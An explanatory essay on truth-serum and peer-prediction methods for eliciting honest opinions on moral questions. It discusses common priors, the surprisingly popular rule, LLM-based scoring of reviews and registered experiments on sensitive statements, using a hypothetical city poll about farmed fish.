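Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) ask in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this may still answer Florida if her pay depends on agreeing with others. Their solution assumes that people who know more can predict what people who know less will say. Participants give their own answer and can add the answers that less careful people would give, and the method pays more for the deeper information.

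This looks promising for moral questions, since a resident who has thought about fish can usually remember her first reaction. But the organiser has to know which answers are deeper, or learn this from many similar questions. Suppose one resident gave up fish after reading the research, and another read the same research and went back to eating it. Each can predict the other's answer, and each may think the other stopped thinking too soon.

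A language model can do a similar job with written answers. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores a review by how much it helps a model predict another person's review of the same item. One version counts only the help beyond what a summary of the item already provides. On reviews from a machine learning conference, average scores fell when a GPT-4 review replaced a human's, and fell further with GPT-3.5. The version with the summary penalised the generated reviews more heavily. Both models are now old, and a current one might well write a review that scores as highly as a person's.

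The city could ask residents for their reasons and put the common slogans into the summary. A resident who writes only "people before animals" would then add nothing to the prediction. This gets around the theorem of Gao and colleagues because the language model supplies prior knowledge of how people's answers are related. The method could still reward a line from a popular documentary that the summary left out. It could also reward two thoughtful residents too little if they reached their views by such different routes that neither's reasons help predict the other's.

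### An honest answer can still be a first reaction

Even if no slogan gets in the way and the truth serum works exactly as intended, it pays residents to report the opinion they hold now. If 30% favour the fish proposal today and 55% would favour it after two weekends of deliberation, a perfectly accurate survey today would give 30%.

Asking residents what they would endorse after reflection doesn't close this gap, because the serum still rewards an honest report of their current guess and doesn't check that guess against what they endorse after actually reflecting. The city could use the serum on panellists' ballots at the end of the second weekend, when their opinions are as considered as they will get, but by then it has already paid for the panel.

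### When each side thinks the other is winning

The truth serum also needs a common prior. For a matter of taste, such as whether someone prefers red or white wine, *Collective Revelation* compares each person's preference to a coin toss whose distribution everyone knows.

Moral communities may have no such shared starting point. Suppose supporters of the fish proposal feel like a tiny minority and think 10% of residents agree with them, while opponents, alarmed by the campaign, think 40% support the proposal. Each side knows the other's estimate and dismisses it. The table gives the information scores that each side expects if everyone else is honest.

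| Real opinion | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | −1.25 | 0.36 |
| Opponent | 0.55 | −0.16 |

Both sides now expect to do better by lying. A supporter thinks opponents have greatly overestimated support, so he expects "no" to be surprisingly common. An opponent thinks supporters have underestimated it, so he expects "yes" to be surprisingly common.

This can't happen under a common prior, because holding an opinion would then be evidence that others share it. It seems quite possible in a moral dispute. People learn what their neighbours think from news sources and activists with reasons to exaggerate the other side's strength, and they may have no agreed way to correct for the exaggeration.

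### Surprisingly popular with whom?

The surprisingly popular rule identified state capitals correctly without an answer key, but only because some respondents knew the answer. On a moral question, there may be no right answer to know, and an answer can be surprisingly popular even if the people who chose it have no relevant knowledge.

Suppose a sect makes up 5% of a city, and only its members believe that eating fish on a Tuesday is a grave sin. The members correctly estimate that 5% of residents hold this belief, while everyone else guesses 1%. The average prediction is 1.2%. Because the true figure is higher than that, the surprisingly popular answer is that eating fish on a Tuesday is a grave sin.

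The sect passes the same test as the people who knew about Harrisburg, because it understands outsiders better than they understand it. Early campaigners against slavery might have passed it too. To distinguish the sect from the campaigners, the city would need other evidence of who had noticed something true, and people disagree about what counts as such evidence on moral questions. If there is no fact about fish independent of what residents value, the rule can at most show that the city has underestimated a group.

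### A registered test with sensitive statements

In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville (2025) tested the truth serum on statements people may be embarrassed to agree with. The study was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the hypotheses and analysis before anyone collected data. The 877 participants rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups", and others were about men and older people.

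Participants answered in two parts, about two days apart. In the two truth serum groups, the top-scoring half in each part earned a £0.50 bonus. One of these groups received the first bonus before starting the second part, in case seeing real money made people trust the method. The third group received only the ordinary payment. All three groups predicted other people's answers, so the prediction task can't explain differences between them.

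Neville expected the truth serum to raise agreement, on the theory that people usually hide such views.

| Group | Participants | Average total (possible range 10–50) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 295 | 25.02 |
| Truth serum | 289 | 23.08 |
| Truth serum with early bonus | 293 | 22.85 |

Agreement was 0.36 standard deviations lower in the two truth serum groups combined than in the ordinary group (95% interval 0.22 to 0.49). The registered test could detect only an increase, so the result formally fails to support the hypothesis, but a two-sided test would have found a significant decrease. The early bonus made almost no difference, at −0.03 standard deviations (−0.17 to 0.11).

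Neville offers two main explanations. Participants who knew that an algorithm would judge their truthfulness may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, especially as the bonuses were small. That would be the kind of conformity the serum is meant to prevent. Alternatively, the scoring may have made people think harder and reject a lazy stereotype, such as that younger people are usually more productive at work. In that case, the lower figure would be the more honest one, and it was wrong to assume that people answering honestly would admit to worse opinions.

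The data don't show which is right. Answers to four of the ten statements differed clearly between groups, three towards the more respectable position and one away from it. If the serum made people think harder, they might have taken longer, but only the group without the early bonus did, and only in the first part. Neville had to guess which answers people consider respectable, so it would help to ask a separate group. The journal version of *Does Truth Pay?* describes itself as the second registered report to challenge the method, after Schoenegger and Verheyen's failed replication.

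An earlier experiment tested the truth serum on shoppers' ethical choices. Researchers interviewed 800 customers of an organic food chain in Rome, Milan and Palermo. On six cards, customers chose between packets of pasta that differed in features such as a fair price for producers, care for the environment and treatment of workers. They also predicted other customers' choices. One group had no incentive for accuracy, another could win €30 shopping coupons for good predictions, and a third could win them under the truth serum.

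People's answers about themselves implied higher payments than their predictions about others did, which suggests that they exaggerated their own virtue. The truth serum didn't significantly change the average amount, although the researchers found a significant effect on the accuracy of the responses. This is weak support for using it on moral questions, because if people were exaggerating, a working truth serum should have lowered the average.

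### Which moral disagreements the guarantees allow

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes the serum as removing "all bias in favor of consensus", and on Prelec's assumptions it does. This theoretical advantage helps residents who already have an unpopular opinion, but it doesn't give residents who have only a slogan a reason to form an opinion.

Qiu and colleagues' theorem about large, varied pools also addresses the problem of different priors, provided the priors differ within limits. A lie designed to exploit one person's beliefs is less likely to benefit the liar when the score averages over many people with different beliefs.

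The limits apply to what people predict about one another's answers, so people can disagree fiercely about a moral question and still be well within them. Two residents may each think the other's view of abortion monstrous and still agree that about half the city holds each view. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the limits will usually hold if everyone gives every answer at least a 1% chance. For a yes-or-no question, their formula requires about 7,200 participants and as many experts if this minimum also holds after people hear someone else's answer. The tolerances are the same as those that gave 1,300 before.

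Disagreements exceed the limits when one community finds an answer unthinkable. Suppose members of a strict congregation are certain that no sincere person would say blasphemy should be legal, while their neighbours think that 90% of people would say so. The ratio of 0.9 to zero is infinite, so no pool is large enough for the theorem to apply. Something similar could happen with torture or incest, where many people assign zero probability to an honest answer on the other side.

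The question of farmed fish is probably an easier case, because most residents can imagine a sincere neighbour on either side. But if everyone in a large, varied pool repeats "people before animals" together, the theorem offers no protection, no matter how close their priors are.
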